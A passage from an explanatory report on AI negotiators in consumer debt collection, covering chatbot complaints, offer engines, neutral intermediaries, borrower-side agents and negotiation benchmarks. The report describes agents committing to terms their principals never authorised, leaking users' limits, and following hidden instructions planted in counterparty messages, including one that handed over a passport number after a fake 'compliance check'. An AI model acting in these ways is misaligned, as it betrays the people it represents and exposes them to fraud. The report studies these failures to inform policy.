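Supporters of AI negotiation would say the lender should add bereavement to its policy. Every grieving borrower would then get a pause, not only those who happened to reach a kind collector. The lender could also let the system grant a two-week pause to anyone who asks, which would cover many unforeseen situations. Discretion also has drawbacks. Collectors may be more generous to people who are articulate or pleasant, and a collector on commission may bend the rules against the borrower.

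Human collectors can show borrowers leniency that the lender would have refused to authorise, and even a better policy for an AI system would not reproduce it. How much borrowers would lose if AI replaced collectors depends on how often collectors bend rules in their favour. Complaint records are little help in finding this out because borrowers have no reason to complain about a favour, and collectors have good reason not to write it down.

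### Finding someone to appeal to

In early 2026, the American financial technology company Bilt relaunched its credit cards, which customers can use to pay rent, with a new bank partner. Customers then reported missed rent and mortgage payments that left them with late fees. They also described AI customer service agents that could not carry out requests, give basic information or resolve problems. The advocacy group Protect Borrowers wrote to the CFPB about these reports in March, as it explains in *Bilt's Embrace of Agentic AI to Provide Customer Service Highlights Emerging Risks* (2026).

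Christina, a law student in Boston, told the group that Bilt had charged her immediately but paid her rent almost a week late, though it had promised to release the money within two business days. When she texted the company, it sent an automated reply that it was too busy and that she should email. She emailed and got a generic response that did not address the problem. Other customers reportedly learned that no live specialist was available because of high demand, and the company kept sending them back to chatbots.

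In the letter, the group asked the CFPB to supervise Bilt and Cardless, which issues and processes Bilt's cards, and to take enforcement action where appropriate. The group said the reported practices "may violate" federal laws on credit cards and lending, and were evidence of potentially unfair, deceptive or abusive conduct. These allegations draw partly on social media posts that a journalist had collected, which can't be used to work out what share of customers had trouble. The group's announcement includes no response from Bilt.

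The case also differs from debt negotiation. According to the letter, Bilt's handling of the move to a new bank caused the late payments, so AI may have had no part in them. The letter's complaint about the AI agents is that they left customers unable to get the errors corrected, which would matter just as much to a borrower whose repayment plan contained a mistake.

Such cases have influenced regulation. New York City cited research by Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy when it proposed its chatbot rule in October, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). The rule would ban "doom loops", in which a customer repeats the same steps without getting help. The rule covers customer service in general, so the city's reliance on the research is not evidence about how AI negotiators bargain.

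A borrower who gets nowhere with the firm can try a regulator, but may wait a long time. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints of all kinds in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million it received in 2024. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the bureau is changing its complaint portal in response to misuse. Protect Borrowers says the bureau planned only a few dozen examinations of companies in 2026, all virtual.

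Some customers cannot go to court either. indebt's *OpenAI Now Does Consumer Finance. What Could Go Wrong?* quotes a protest by 25 public interest groups against Bank of America, which had added a forced arbitration clause to its online banking agreement. Customers bound by such a clause give up their right to a jury trial.

Weak regulators and arbitration clauses also affect people wronged by human collectors, so they are only partly an objection to AI. AI may even help borrowers in one respect, because a recording could prove what the system offered. But automation can remove the easiest kind of appeal, which is to ask for a supervisor during the call. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) warned that firms would have strong financial incentives to replace human support.

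Engineers can build a reliable transfer to staff, but the firm has to employ enough people to answer, which the law may not always require. From January 2027, California will make businesses with more than $500 million in revenue try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes, according to *NYC Proposes Rule To End AI Chatbot Doom Loops* (Farrington, 2026). CollectWise, which reported annualised revenue of $2 million, would be far below that threshold.

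### The claim to a human hearing

One objection to AI negotiators would apply even if they made no mistakes and offered every borrower the best terms available. Someone who asks for more time because they cannot feed their children wants another person to understand the situation and take responsibility for the answer. Software can produce a sympathetic reply without anyone having considered the request. On this view, a borrower in hardship is entitled to be heard by a person, much as a defendant is entitled to appear before a judge even when the judge could reach the same verdict from the file.

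Public opinion gives some indirect support to the case for leaving negotiation to people. Consumer Reports surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. Three in four were at least somewhat worried that financial firms' use of AI might lead to biased or unfair treatment, and 8% thought existing law protected them adequately. Delicia Hand, who wrote the organisation's analysis, told the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast that 77% wanted the right to opt out of AI-driven decisions on major financial matters.

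The survey asked about financial services as a whole, including uses such as fraud detection, where respondents' experiences were better. People who want to opt out of an automated decision also do not necessarily want to discuss their debts with a stranger. Hand herself said she was "not necessarily saying we slow down AI" and that lower costs and more personal service were worth achieving.

Supporters of AI negotiators can reply that few borrowers get a proper hearing now, because a collector who reads from a script and cannot change the terms cannot give them one. Some borrowers would rather talk to a machine because they feel less judged. If the hearing is for the borrower's benefit, the borrower should be free to decline it, so the case for a human hearing supports a right to reach a person with authority rather than a ban on AI negotiators.

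That reply is persuasive for borrowers who know what they are giving up. Others may not realise that a person could offer them better terms, or may be too ashamed or tired to ask. If borrowers have to insist on negotiating with a person, those who get to do so will tend to be people like Ben, who are confident enough to argue.

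## Narrower roles for AI in the negotiation

Some proposals keep AI in the conversation but limit its power to bargain for the lender. An offer engine can set the terms, so that the LLM only explains them. A neutral AI can look for improvements after the lender and borrower have made a deal. The borrower can also have an AI agent to negotiate with the lender's system, which stays in place. Much of the evidence comes from people trading web domains and second-hand goods, so it is only a rough guide to debt negotiations.

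### An offer engine that sets the terms

The argument for an offer engine starts with LLM training, which, according to Zowie, pushes a model towards helpful, plausible answers. When a borrower cannot pay the full amount, the most helpful-sounding reply is often a longer plan or a smaller instalment. If the LLM controls the terms, that reply becomes an offer the lender never approved. Filters that block certain phrases catch only some of these cases.

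If an LLM invents an offer, the lender may have to honour a $1,200 settlement that its policy does not allow, or may refuse after the borrower has sent the first payment. An offer engine prevents this, provided the software also stops the LLM from mentioning any figure that the engine did not return.

Zowie also claims that a better model does not make the LLM-only design safer, because a more fluent system commits to unapproved terms more easily. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides some evidence against this. In 9,840 negotiations where one LLM bought supplies from another, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and 0% for the strongest. But the models had the profit formulas in their instructions and neither side pleaded hardship, whereas Zowie is worried more about appeals to sympathy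 than about arithmetic errors.

A better reason to use an offer engine is that people can check it. The four terms that Wang and colleagues studied have 439,208 possible combinations if the lender works in whole percentages, days and months. A programmer could check every combination against the lender's policy in a few seconds, but nobody could check every sentence an LLM might produce.

An engine that controls the terms still leaves the LLM a lot of influence. Suppose it permits three plans for a borrower who has lost a job: a $1,400 settlement, repayment of the full $2,000 over 20 months, or a three-month pause. The LLM might describe only the full repayment at first and mention the settlement only if the borrower objects. If the LLM can choose which plans to mention and in what order, it has 15 ways to present them, and only six include all three. All 15 would pass a test of whether each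 offer was permitted.

The LLM's wording can also influence which plan borrowers choose. For example, it could describe the full repayment as "only $100 a month" without giving the total. Many borrowers will ask which plan they should take. Refusing to answer would make the LLM's explanation much less useful, but answering may decide the outcome, and the engine has no control over the reasons the LLM gives.

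The engine also depends on the LLM for its facts. If the LLM fails to record a job loss, the engine applies its rules correctly but without that fact. Zowie says its system logs the conditions it checked, so a reviewer could see that the job loss was missing. The log is useful for finding mistakes, but it is weaker as proof in a dispute because the company also says the database can be changed.

Some of these gaps have simple fixes. The engine could set the order of the plans and send the borrower the full list by text before accepting an answer. It could also include a question about recent loss of work in every call, instead of relying on the LLM to detect it. With enough of these fixes, the call becomes a form that the system reads aloud and explains. That is probably safer for most borrowers, but loses much of the flexibility that made an AI negotiator attractive.

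### A neutral intermediary after the deal

An alternative to the lender's offer engine is a neutral AI that works for both sides. In 1985 the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed what he called a post-settlement settlement, in which the parties would first make a deal as usual and then let a trusted third party suggest a better one. The original deal would stand unless both accepted the replacement.

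Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested the idea with 344 people recruited online in the United States. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. They chatted by text and could make binding offers. Everyone earned $3, plus up to $3 more depending on how good the final deal was for them. Partners did not compete for this bonus.

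For some pairs, the first agreement was final. For the others, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had the agreement and the chat transcript, but it could not see either person's confidential instructions unless that person shared them. It then used both interviews to write a revised agreement, which took effect only if both people accepted it.

The main results come from the 319 participants who reached an agreement and rated it. They scored each statement from 1 to 7.

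| Statement | No intermediary | AI intermediary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 |
| The agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 |
| The agreement is clear and easy to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04, not significant |

Both people accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. One person rejected it in nine pairs, and both did in one.

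The AI's revisions left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. The AI added details that people had left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would cover the transfer fees. Only 12 pairs had included anything besides a price in their own agreement.

Earlier software had much less success. In a study Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of 163 pairs who had reached inefficient deals improved them afterwards. The software relied on preferences people had stated before bargaining, and it made them reopen talks with each other. An LLM can ask people what they want once the deal is done and write the new version itself.

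The satisfaction results are weaker evidence than the acceptance rate. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the increase in satisfaction may come from the extra attention or from hearing that the AI was looking for "win-win" improvements, as Yang and Nyarko acknowledge. The acceptance rate is stronger evidence because anyone who disliked the revision could keep the original deal. Still, accepting an extra clause is easy when the domain is fictional and nobody has to carry out the agreement.

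#### Why people can reveal more after a deal

Suppose the buyer needs the domain for a product launch next week. A seller who finds out during the negotiation can hold out for more money. Once they have agreed on $2,500, the seller can no longer use the deadline to raise the price, because the buyer can reject any change to the deal. The buyer can then safely mention the launch, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

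One objection is that people might keep hiding information in the second stage to get more of any further gains, since it is another negotiation with the first deal as the new fallback. But an experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite suggests that people share information more readily once the price is set. Suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred for a project, and it was also the cheapest for them to serve. Only 42% recommended it before the auction that set the price, when competition could have taken away their savings. After the auction, 94% of the winners recommended it.

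#### Would it work between a lender and a borrower?

Some changes to a repayment plan would probably benefit both the lender and the borrower. Suppose a borrower has agreed to repay $1,200 in monthly instalments due on the 1st but gets paid on the 5th. Because of the mismatch, the borrower has only a 60% chance of finishing the plan, and failed plans stop halfway on average. The lender can expect 0.6 × $1,200 + 0.4 × $600 = $960. If moving the due date raises the chance to 75%, the lender can expect $1,050 and the borrower is less likely to default, even though the debt is the same.

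A debt continues after the parties make a deal. A borrower on a repayment plan may need to negotiate again within months, whereas the buyer of a domain pays once and may never meet the seller again. If a borrower tells the intermediary that a sister could lend them $500 in an emergency, and the lender finds out, the lender will know that the borrower could ask the sister for money after a missed payment. A lender could also use evidence of hardship to decide whether to sue quickly or refuse a future loan. The borrower can speak safely to the intermediary only if the lender never gets the information.

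Yang and Nyarko call their AI an "information fiduciary", a third party that may not harm people by using or revealing what they tell it. Legal scholars disagree about whether companies can take on such duties. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company cannot be loyal to its users while serving its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replies that the law often deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that a firm's duties differ from its managers'. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker in their experiment, where the AI serves two individuals in a single sale and does not make money from their information.

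That defence would be much weaker for debt. The lender would probably choose and pay for the intermediary, and would use it in thousands of cases. A provider whose revisions often favoured borrowers could lose the contract. A lender might also pay more for a service that told it what borrowers had said. A regulator could require independent funding and ban the intermediary from passing on borrowers' information, but borrowers would have to trust that the ban worked.

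Even a neutral intermediary could leave an unfair deal in place. Suppose the borrower who qualified for the $1,400 settlement has agreed to pay $1,580. If the AI behaves as it did in the experiment, it will leave the amount alone and improve the payment dates. Both sides accept, and the borrower feels better about the deal but still pays $180 too much. If the AI did propose a lower amount, the lender could veto it.

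The intermediary may know about the discount only because the lender disclosed it in confidence. If so, the intermediary would breach its duty to the lender by telling the borrower. To work for debt, the arrangement would need an exception for anything the borrower is already entitled to, or a check of the policy before the first deal.

### An AI agent for the borrower

A borrower's own agent would not have to be neutral, so it could ask for every available hardship option and refuse a bad offer without embarrassment. It could also be more patient than the person it represents. In Liang and Xu's experiments, how patient the agents were instructed to be accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. A borrower with rent due on Friday might accept the first offer, but could instruct an agent to bargain as if there were no hurry. This may work less well in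 practice, since both sides in the experiments knew how patient the other was supposed to be, and a lender may not believe a borrower who claims to be in no hurry.

The weakness of this proposal is that lenders can usually afford better models than consumers can. Several experiments have measured what happens when one side has a worse model.

#### What a weaker model costs

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports simulated negotiations in which nine models bought and sold electronics, vehicles and property. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more in total as buyers and received 7% to 14% less as sellers.

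Those payment figures mostly reflect expensive property, since the average payment was about $1.4 million. The models are also old, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current systems. But changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer altered the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller altered it by at most 2.6. That should worry borrowers, because if debt works in a similar way, the lender's choice of model could affect the settlement more than theirs.

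Some AI buyers also exceeded their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to pay more than its user could afford in 11.8% of cases, compared with 2.7% for o3, the strongest negotiator overall. The problem was worse when budgets were low. Other buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above retail. Zhu and colleagues note that these buyers had been instructed not to reveal their budget unless necessary.

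In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about which of their belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy. Agents representing the employees then traded without further human input. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

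Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and the same seller, sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

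The people with the weaker model mostly did not notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was balanced, compared with 4.05 for Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. These employees had seen the results from all four markets, whereas a borrower would see only one settlement and have nothing to compare it to.

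Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. In its follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices traded books through agents. When the company reran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. These findings are consistent with the results on patience, because telling an agent to sound tough is different from telling it how long to wait.

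Project Swap also tested how well the agents understood the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books agreed with its user's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for so short a chat. Still, the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users. An agent with a similarly vague idea of a borrower's budget could easily agree to a plan the borrower couldn't afford.

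Liang and Xu found that replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. But a stronger model does not always win a larger share. When models from different companies bargained with each other, Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, the worst result of the three companies' top models. A borrower therefore could not judge an agent's bargaining ability from its general reputation.

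#### Can the agent keep a secret?

A borrower's agent also has to be loyal, keep secrets and stay within its instructions. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested these duties with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated negotiations over things like refunds, hospital bills and rental deposits. Each agent knew the worst terms its user would accept, along with private facts and rules about when to ask permission. The other side was scripted to concede more when the agent shared relevant evidence, but to offer exactly the user's limit and refuse to move if the agent revealed it.

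Across 17 models that anyone can download, the success rate ranged from 6% to 75%. Success meant reaching the right outcome without breaching a duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. A simple rule-based program succeeded 92% of the time, though Liu had written it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked. The models breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached, so a borrower could not assume that an agent that made a deal had done its job.

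Many of the models revealed the user's limit, in anywhere from 2% to 80% of negotiations. In one case, an agent seeking a credit from an internet provider asked for $165 but mentioned in the same message that its minimum was $145, and the provider gave it $145. When Liu added a sentence to the rule-based program's messages that revealed the limit, the program's average share of the possible gain fell from 70% to zero.

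Debt makes it harder to keep the borrower's limit private. The agent in our running example should tell the lender about the lost job, because that qualifies the borrower for the $1,400 settlement, but it should not reveal that the borrower could pay $1,600. However, lenders often want a full budget before they grant hardship terms, and a lender can work out the limit from that budget.

Better instructions may not solve the problem. Liu tested a checklist of the agent's duties on one model, and it made no significant difference. Code that blocked unauthorised commitments stopped nearly all of them but had no effect on what the agent revealed. When the other side's messages contained hidden instructions, models followed them in 5% to 57% of negotiations. One agent handed over a passport number after a fake "compliance check", a trick that a fraudulent debt collector could easily copy.

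These results probably understate what the best agents can do. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and the models that could reason at length did little or no reasoning. The scripted opponent was also harsher than most current LLMs, which often fail to exploit an opponent's limit even when they have learned it. Because every agent faced the same script, the benchmark does not measure how much a borrower loses when the lender has a stronger model.

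#### Who would supply it?

Companies that sell expensive AI agents have little to gain from customers in debt. A free general chatbot may be weaker than the lender's system and have no access to the lender's hardship policy. The borrower would also have to know that help was available before accepting the lender's first offer.

A company could charge a share of what it saves the borrower. If it takes 20%, reducing the $2,000 debt to $1,400 earns it $120, while arranging a three-month pause earns it nothing. The company would therefore have a reason to have its agent recommend a settlement even to someone who only needs time to start a new job. The lender could provide an agent for free, but it would then control both sides of the negotiation.

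Charities and consumer groups have better incentives. Consumer Reports has already published work on loyalty rules for AI agents, which Liu cites, though running a service for borrowers would be a much bigger undertaking. The calls could be cheap. At five cents a minute, 10,000 negotiations of 20 minutes each would cost $10,000. Staff to handle disputes and check that borrowers can afford their plans would cost far more. Public money or a levy on lenders could pay for the staff, as long as lenders had no say in which agent borrowers used.

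## Whether AI negotiators reach fair terms

Borrowers can be content with a bad settlement, so asking them whether the terms were fair is not enough. In February 2025, Wang and colleagues assessed the terms more directly by projecting simulated borrowers' finances for two years after each deal. The LLMs gave away more of the lender's money than human professionals did, but most of the models still left borrowers in worse financial health.

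### How the debt benchmark scores a settlement

The benchmark contains 975 synthetic debt records, which software generated from a financial technology company's real records. The researchers took the reasons for late payment from real conversations. Lenders rarely know a borrower's full finances, so the researchers estimated assets, income and expenses with a simple formula and random noise. Any finding about what these borrowers could afford depends on those estimates.

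Fourteen LLMs played the collector on a test set of 390 records, with a single model playing the borrower every time. Each negotiation had to settle all four repayment terms. The human baseline is the average result of two finance professionals, a small sample of the profession, who did the same task under the same instructions.

The creditor's index, *C*, measures how much the lender recovers and how fast:

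*C* = 0.25*S* + 0.25*R* + 0.2(1 − *t*₂₅ ÷ 180) + 0.15(1 − *t*₅₀ ÷ 360) + 0.15(1 − *t*₁₀₀ ÷ 720)

*S* is the share of borrowers who could complete the plan without their projected assets running out, and *R* is the share of the debt recovered. The three *t* values are the days until the borrower has repaid 25%, 50% and all of it.

The debtor's index, *D*, measures how close the borrower comes to having nothing:

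*D* = 1.2(1 − *L*₁ ÷ 30) + 0.8(1 − *L*₂ ÷ 250) − *V*

*L*₁ is the number of days over two years on which the borrower has assets below 2,000 yuan, and *L*₂ is the number on which those assets are between 2,000 and 5,000 yuan. *V* measures how much the borrower moves up and down a five-step scale of assets. The paper's appendix has 1.5 where this formula has 1.2, but 1.2 reproduces the published scores.

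### Why larger concessions left borrowers worse off

The professionals recovered 98.5% of the debt on average, while the models recovered between 87.2% and 96.3%. The professionals took 17 days to recover a quarter of the money, compared with 21 to 51 days for the models.

OpenAI's GPT-4o was one of the toughest models, but it gave larger discounts and more time than the professionals did. Yet its borrowers scored 0.580 on the debtor's index, compared with 0.736 for the professionals' borrowers.

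Both results can be true because concessions measured as an average may still go to the wrong people. Suppose two borrowers each owe $1,200, and one can spare $200 a month but the other only $70. A good collector gives the first borrower six months to repay and the second eighteen, with no discount for either. Their payments are then $200 and about $67 a month, which both can afford.

A less attentive collector gives both borrowers a 5% discount and fifteen months, so each pays $76 a month. The average plan is now fifteen months instead of twelve and the lender gives up $120, so this collector concedes more on both measures. But the second borrower is $6 short every month, while the first gets help they did not need. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models misjudged borrowers' finances or chose the easiest way to reach an agreement.

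The harm was smaller than the index suggests. Over two years, GPT-4o's borrowers spent 2.4 more days in the lowest asset tier than the professionals' borrowers did, and 6.7 more days in the next tier. Those 2.4 days account for about 60% of the index gap between 0.580 and 0.736, because the formula treats 30 days in the lowest tier as the worst case. A few days with almost no money can matter a lot if rent is due on one of them, but the projection uses average income and expenses, so it cannot show whether that happened.

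### Whose interest the combined score counts

To rank the models, the researchers combined the two indices with a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average that falls sharply if either number is low. They say the creditor's index counts twice as much as the debtor's. The formula squares that factor of two, however, so the creditor's index gets four times the weight:

*combined score* = 1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ *C* + 0.2 ÷ *D*)

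This version reproduces the published table. The formula printed in the appendix has an error in the numerator and would give GPT-4o a score of 1.24, which is impossible for an average of two numbers below one.

The last column below shows what happens if the lender and borrower count equally.

| Collector | Creditor's index | Debtor's index | Published score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
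| Two professionals | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.840 | 0.797 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.816 | 0.698 | 0.789 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o | 0.844 | 0.580 | 0.774 | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.764 | 0.767 | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.732 | 0.793 | 0.743 | 0.761 |

Claude 3.5 is the best model under the published weights, but Qwen2.5-72B overtakes it under equal weights. Among the fourteen models, GPT-4o drops from second place to thirteenth, and the small Qwen2.5-7B rises from thirteenth to second. If the borrower had 80% of the weight, both Qwen models would beat the professionals.

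The negotiations are the same in all of these rankings. A single fairness score depends on a choice about whose interest counts, so a lender or regulator comparing products would learn more from the two separate indices. Recovery arguably deserves more weight, since unpaid debts can make lending more expensive for everyone else. But setting that weight at 80% is a policy decision, and readers can easily miss it in an appendix.

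Some researchers give no weight to the debtor's interests. *EmoDistill* (2026) trains an AI creditor to collect overdue debts from businesses, with instructions to get paid in as few days as possible. Its scoring rubric rewards staying close to the creditor's target and penalises concessions. That may be reasonable between two companies, but the same rubric would reward a consumer lender's system for ignoring a borrower's hardship.

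### What the planner and judge changed

Wang and colleagues tried to improve the collector by adding their planner and judge. With a large Qwen model as the collector, the two components together raised the creditor's index from 0.740 to 0.847 and lowered the debtor's from 0.771 to 0.706. The published combined score rose by 9%, but it would have risen by 2% if it had weighted the two indices equally.

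Using the planner without the judge cut the debtor's index to 0.335, the lowest figure in the paper, and hardly helped the lender. A planner settles on a strategy soon after the borrower first explains the problem, so perhaps nothing corrected the planner when it misinterpreted that explanation.

The results were worse for debtors when the collector was the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Adding both components cut the debtor's index from 0.793 to 0.525 and raised the average time in the lowest asset tier from 2.8 days to 6.7. The paper reports that the combined score improved from 0.737 to 0.783, but those two figures fit a weight of 0.9 on the creditor, while the rest of the paper fits a weight of 0.8. At 0.8 the improvement disappears, and with equal weights the score falls from 0.761 to 0.643.

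The weighting also affected training, because the researchers trained the small model further on transcripts with high combined scores, and it learned to favor recovery. The best of the resulting versions scored 0.787 for the creditor, up from 0.731, and 0.632 for the debtor, down from 0.793.

### Borrowers who agree too easily

The models in that benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, and lenders can now use much stronger ones. Yang and colleagues published a somewhat newer test, DebtBench, in July 2026. It contains 11,000 simulated borrowers who differ in temperament, way of speaking and financial knowledge. The researchers set aside 1,000 of them to compare 16 collectors, including Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5.

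One of the 16 models was DebtGPT, a small model the researchers had trained from Qwen3-8B to pursue both value for the creditor and a good conversation. Comparing it with Qwen3-8B shows the effect of that training.

| | Qwen3-8B | DebtGPT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 73.2% | 84.1% | 89.0% |
| Share of all debt collected | 69.4% | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| First payment passed the affordability test | 94.9% | 94.8% | 98.4% |
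| Instalments passed the affordability test | 94.5% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Borrower satisfaction, scored by an LLM | 7.17 | 7.29 | 7.02 |

After training, DebtGPT collected more because it reached more agreements. The average discount, calculated from the share of debt collected and the share of agreements, stayed about the same, at 5.2% before training and 5.4% after. The affordability results also barely changed. This is a fairly good result for a model whose reward had no separate term for affordability.

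Passing the affordability tests proves little, however, because neither test subtracts rent, food or other living costs. A first payment passes if it takes no more than 85% of the borrower's assets plus any income due before the deadline. Instalments pass if they take no more than 95% of monthly income. A borrower who earns $2,000 a month and spends $1,800 on necessities could agree to pay $1,900 a month, and the instalments would still pass. The 5% of DebtGPT's plans that failed must have exceeded at least one of these limits.

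Yang and colleagues also sorted the borrowers into four types and averaged the results across collectors. The discounts below are calculated by the same division as before.

| Borrower type | Share of borrowers | Reached agreement | Average discount | Instalments passed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 38% | 52.8% | 6.2% | 97.4% | 6.13 |
| Avoidant | 31% | 65.1% | 3.6% | 95.6% | 6.98 |
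| Helpless | 25% | 80.4% | 4.2% | 90.7% | 7.53 |
| Cooperative | 6% | 86.1% | 3.1% | 99.6% | 7.76 |

Helpless borrowers agreed far more often than confrontational ones, and their plans were the least affordable. Between 7% and 8% of helpless borrowers ended up with instalments above 95% of their income, compared with between 1% and 2% of confrontational borrowers. Yet the LLM scoring the conversations rated the helpless borrowers as much more satisfied. A firm that monitored only agreements and satisfaction would think it was serving them well.

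Confrontational borrowers who reached a deal got twice the discount of cooperative ones, about $125 against $63 on a $2,000 debt. Rudeness may not have earned them the larger discount, because the types could differ in wealth, and confrontational borrowers may have refused any deal without a discount. But helpless borrowers had the most trouble affording their plans and still got smaller discounts than confrontational ones, which is hard to defend when the collectors' rules reserved discounts for genuine hardship.

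### How LLMs bargain outside debt collection

Experiments with other goods help explain these results, and several also found that LLMs concede easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people, in groups of three, trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They then repeated the games with LLMs.

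In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o captured 62%. People mostly proposed swapping similar numbers of chips, and the other players often refused. The LLMs made cautious offers, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and accepted most proposals they received. Humans and LLMs never played each other, so the experiment does not show which would have gained more.

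Qian and colleagues think this habit may come from training on cooperative conversations, where agreement is usually the right outcome. They also warn that people who learn they are dealing with a compliant machine may start to bargain harder. In debt collection, that would help borrowers who know to do this but not those who accept the first offer, and the lender might tighten its terms for everyone to make up the loss.

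#### The first number and the edge of the range

LLMs also depend heavily on the first figure proposed. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. The first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, while how much the buyer and seller each cared about price predicted it only weakly.

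People are open to the same influence, but in debt collection the lender nearly always speaks first and usually opens with the full balance. Wang and colleagues instructed their simulated borrower to expect no discount and a first payment of 25% to 50%, so it also began the negotiation with expectations that favored the lender.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI models bargained over the price of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between. When four small OpenAI models each bargained against a copy of itself, two of them typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire $10,000 gain from the sale.

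The models' settlements also depended little on which side had the better alternatives. With details of the house in its instructions, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the buyer was in a strong position or a weak one. With a strong buyer, o4-mini settled at $235,000, but at $225,000 when the researchers removed the details of the house and nearby sales. In the running example, a swing like that would move the whole $300 surplus from one side to the other because of background text.

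Shah and colleagues studied four small models made by one company, which is too narrow a sample to support their conclusion that better models do not negotiate better. Liang and Xu found that stronger models avoided loss-making deals and left less value unclaimed.

#### Knowing the other side's limits

The car experiment gives some reason to doubt the earlier worry that a lender with an estimate of the borrower's budget would hold out for nearly all of it, at least if the lender is an LLM that hasn't been prompted to do so. Cosentino and colleagues gave some sellers a ranked list of what the buyer cared about, and those sellers did worse than sellers without it. The seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal.

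The sellers correctly identified the buyer's priorities in their written reasoning, but they used this knowledge to accommodate the buyer and often asked for nothing in return. The researchers then required both sides to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted back. When each side had the other's priorities, the requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient.

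*PrefBench* (2026) tested LLM sellers in 7,500 simulated negotiations over customised vehicles. The sellers could see a description of each buyer but not how much the buyer was willing to pay. They closed more than 99% of deals, but the best of them earned only slightly more than a seller that set prices at random. A simple programmed rule for making concessions earned far more.

That last result is less reassuring for borrowers than it may seem, because a lender can put the programmed rule in an offer engine and use the LLM only to conduct the conversation. Stronger models may also learn to bargain this way without a programmed rule. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened with an extreme price and conceded slowly, and it won the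 largest share of the gains and completed the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and completed the fewest deals.

A collector that lowers its offer in steps can end up charging people different prices. Suppose it asks for $1,600, then $1,500 and then $1,400, and two borrowers can each afford $1,600 at most. If one accepts immediately and the other waits for $1,400, the first pays $200 more. In ordinary trade, a buyer who accepts early may want the goods more, but a borrower may accept early out of fear or shame, or because nobody told them the price could fall.

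The terms also depend on what the firm rewards in training. Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller models in two stages. Imitating good negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Rewarding them for results then restored the deals but lost some of the gains. The reward did not distinguish between walking away from a bad deal and accepting one, so it pushed the models towards agreement. An AI debt collector trained to maximise promises to pay would have a similar fault, though the borrower would be the one harmed.

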